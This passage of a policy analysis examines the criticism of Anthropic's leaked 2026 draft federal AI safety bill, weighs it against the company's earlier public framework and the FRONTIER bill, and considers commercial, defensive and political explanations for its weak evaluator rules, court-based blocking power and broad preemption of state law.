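The sharpest criticism came from people who usually want the same kind of law as Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, published in Transformer, Hashim (2026) argued that the company's business interests had won out over its concern for safety. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Alex Bores also criticised the draft, although a group funded by Anthropic had supported his campaign for Congress.

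Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required a court to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would probably make a court order restricting a frontier model harder to get than it is under existing law, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that no federal agency or official other than Commerce could suspend a model.

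Hashim's other main objection was that the draft was rigid. If Congress displaced the state laws and gave Commerce no power to set standards, only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules. Congress has taken years to agree on any AI safety law, while Anthropic expects the technology to change radically within a year or two. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research group that works on AI auditing, told him that a law preempting state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

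Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered in a public statement. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the statement, with Mowshowitz's replies. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to know what Anthropic's framework would look like as a bill. He said the draft did not contain everything the company would eventually like to see in law, and that some ideas, such as Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development, were too new to write into legislation.

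Cimino said the power to block models was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that the government never used it. He compared the draft's procedure with court orders against urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He acknowledged that a court could act without first notifying the developer, but thought the government should be able to take a model down immediately and argue about it afterwards. FRONTIER comes closer to allowing this than the draft does.

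Cimino replied that Anthropic had copied the harm thresholds from California law and that they did not excuse companies from liability, but he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. The California precedent is a reasonable defence against the charge that Anthropic invented a high bar for itself, especially as FRONTIER has the same one. But California uses the thresholds mainly to decide what companies must plan for and report. A threshold that suits a safety plan may be too high for an emergency power, because officials may have little time left to act once they can prove an imminent risk to more than 50 people.

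Cimino said the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He wanted to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. The draft already let states protect children and whistleblowers. It also preserved lawsuits under state common law, so it had no liability shield like the one in Illinois's SB 3444.

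Hashim also credited the draft with improving on FRONTIER through good rules on companies' security and ways to handle models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research. Automated research is probably the most commercially sensitive of these areas, because frontier developers rely on it to build their next models. A company that wanted only light rules would have had little reason to add a provision on it.

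### Comparing the draft with Anthropic's public proposals

The draft does badly on the consistency test when compared with the framework Anthropic had published four months earlier, in June. There, Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that the government publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them, rate their work, and perhaps assign them to developers at random. Bullock's criticism of the draft is essentially the same argument Anthropic made in the framework.

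In the framework, Anthropic also said that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Its public summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, repeated this condition more simply. The draft preempted state laws without meeting it. This is the clearest inconsistency, because Anthropic had made agreement on strong federal rules a precondition for preemption. Cimino pointed out that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, which makes the problem worse because the company had said states should keep their powers if the federal law was incomplete.

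The framework gives the draft's court procedure more support. It listed several ways to restrain a regulator, including making the agency file a lawsuit instead of imposing remedies itself, and said that legislators could begin with a lighter approach. But it would have let the agency act when a developer had skipped a required evaluation or when an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, while the draft required an imminent risk.

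Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is harder to reconcile with the draft. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to block or reverse a release if a model failed to meet high safety standards. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a plane is safe before it carries passengers, but under the draft, a developer could release a model unless Commerce persuaded a judge that it was dangerous. The essay did ask for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, so the draft's concern with abuse of power was not new.

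The tightening test also counts against Anthropic. In June it asked for a government power to block models, which went further than any proposal then in Congress. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) also said its ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration. Six weeks later the sponsors of FRONTIER proposed such a power, and the summer's hacking incidents made a federal law more likely. Anthropic then circulated a draft with a weaker version, so its request was strongest when it was least likely to succeed. It had done nearly the reverse with SB 1047 in 2024, moving towards support as the bill came close to passing.

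This evidence has limits. Anthropic could have offered its draft as a source of ideas without opposing FRONTIER, and it may have put more effort into the security provisions than into the wording on preemption. It also wrote legislative text, which commits a company to more than ExxonMobil's general endorsement of a carbon tax did. But Anthropic wrote the text for a few congressional offices, and the public learned what it contained only because somebody leaked it.

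### Three explanations for the draft

Commercial interest is the simplest explanation. In August Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day. If a provisional order under FRONTIER stopped models that earned half of that for 45 days, the company would lose about $4 billion in revenue, less whatever customers spent on its older models. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, and investors dislike the risk of a sudden shutdown. Avoiding that risk would be worth far more than any saving on audits.

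The draft does not fit the accusation that Anthropic wants rules to shut out competitors. Self-certified evaluators and a weak blocking power would help its rivals too, and a licensing system would have kept out new competitors more effectively. If the motive was commercial, the draft looks like a hedge against harsher rules. States were considering stronger laws, and the draft would have displaced several kinds of them.

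Anthropic also had good reason to fear arbitrary government action. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk, and in June 2026 the government had barred foreigners from using its two newest models. FRONTIER would let the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, suspend models, and would prevent the courts from intervening for up to 45 days. A company in Anthropic's position could sincerely want dangerous models blocked and still not want this official to decide alone. Hashim and Mowshowitz, two of the draft's harshest critics, accept that the company was trying to protect itself from the government.

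This explains why the draft gives the decision to a judge who owes Commerce no deference, but it explains other clauses less well. FRONTIER already bars federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the procedure it sets out. Anthropic could have kept that clause and added a quick hearing before a judge. Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, it might not have prevented an order like the one in June, the kind of action Anthropic had most reason to fear.

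Fear of the government can partly explain the lack of licensing, because an administration could refuse licences to evaluators it disliked. But the framework had suggested other safeguards, such as paying evaluators from a common industry fund, that would have given officials little power over Anthropic. The draft also did not need to stop states from regulating evaluators. If the revision Cimino promised lets states set strict standards for evaluators, Anthropic will have accepted a real burden without giving Washington more control over it. That would favour fear of arbitrary power over commercial interest as the explanation.

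A third possibility is that Anthropic was guessing what Congress could pass. Cimino said that some members had deep reservations about any bill that did not also limit regulation, and a strong proposal would protect nobody if it failed. Many of Anthropic's earlier choices fit this account, including its endorsement of SB 53 after legislators had removed the audits.

The guess would have been strange by September. Three House Republicans had already sponsored a stronger bill, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state laws. A negotiator who expects to compromise rarely opens with less than the other side has offered. However, a bill with sponsors may still lack the votes to pass, and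 Anthropic may have learned from private conversations that FRONTIER had little chance.

Fear of arbitrary government action best explains the role the draft gives to courts, while commercial interest better explains the weak rules for evaluators and the broad preemption of state law. The two motives are hard to separate because an unjustified order to withdraw a model would also cost Anthropic a lot of money. Whatever its motive, a company should still explain why it dropped its own published conditions.

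### The companies' positions and the state of the bills

Comparing Anthropic with its rivals is unfair because the rivals have not had to defend a leaked draft. Semafor reported that frontier labs and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff feedback on a text that nobody had released. If those comments became public, some might look worse than Anthropic's bill. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September, urging members to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Such a general appeal commits the company to little. Judging OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI by the standard applied to Anthropic would require knowing which clauses of FRONTIER they would accept.

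Anthropic may also have affected the Senate's negotiations. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026), citing Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put an agreement on hold by late October. John Thune leads the Senate's Republicans, so the bill had a realistic route to a vote. The report does not specify the disagreements. If Anthropic objected that the bill would override state laws in return for too little, as its framework argues, that would be good evidence of principle, but if it objected to the government's power to block models, as its draft does, that would be evidence against it. The delay alone should therefore not change anyone's estimate of whether Anthropic is acting on principle.

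FRONTIER has moved slowly. The House referred it to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved had reached the House floor. By early December there was no report that either chamber had passed FRONTIER or the Senate bill, or that Anthropic had released its revised wording.

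Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. Some on the left want much more than FRONTIER offers. Senator Bernie Sanders has planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Ro Khanna has called for a new agency, certification of new models, and criminal penalties for companies. A company therefore has a reason to accept a deal before January if it mainly wants a mild federal law to displace stricter state laws, and a reason to wait if it wants the strongest law it can get.
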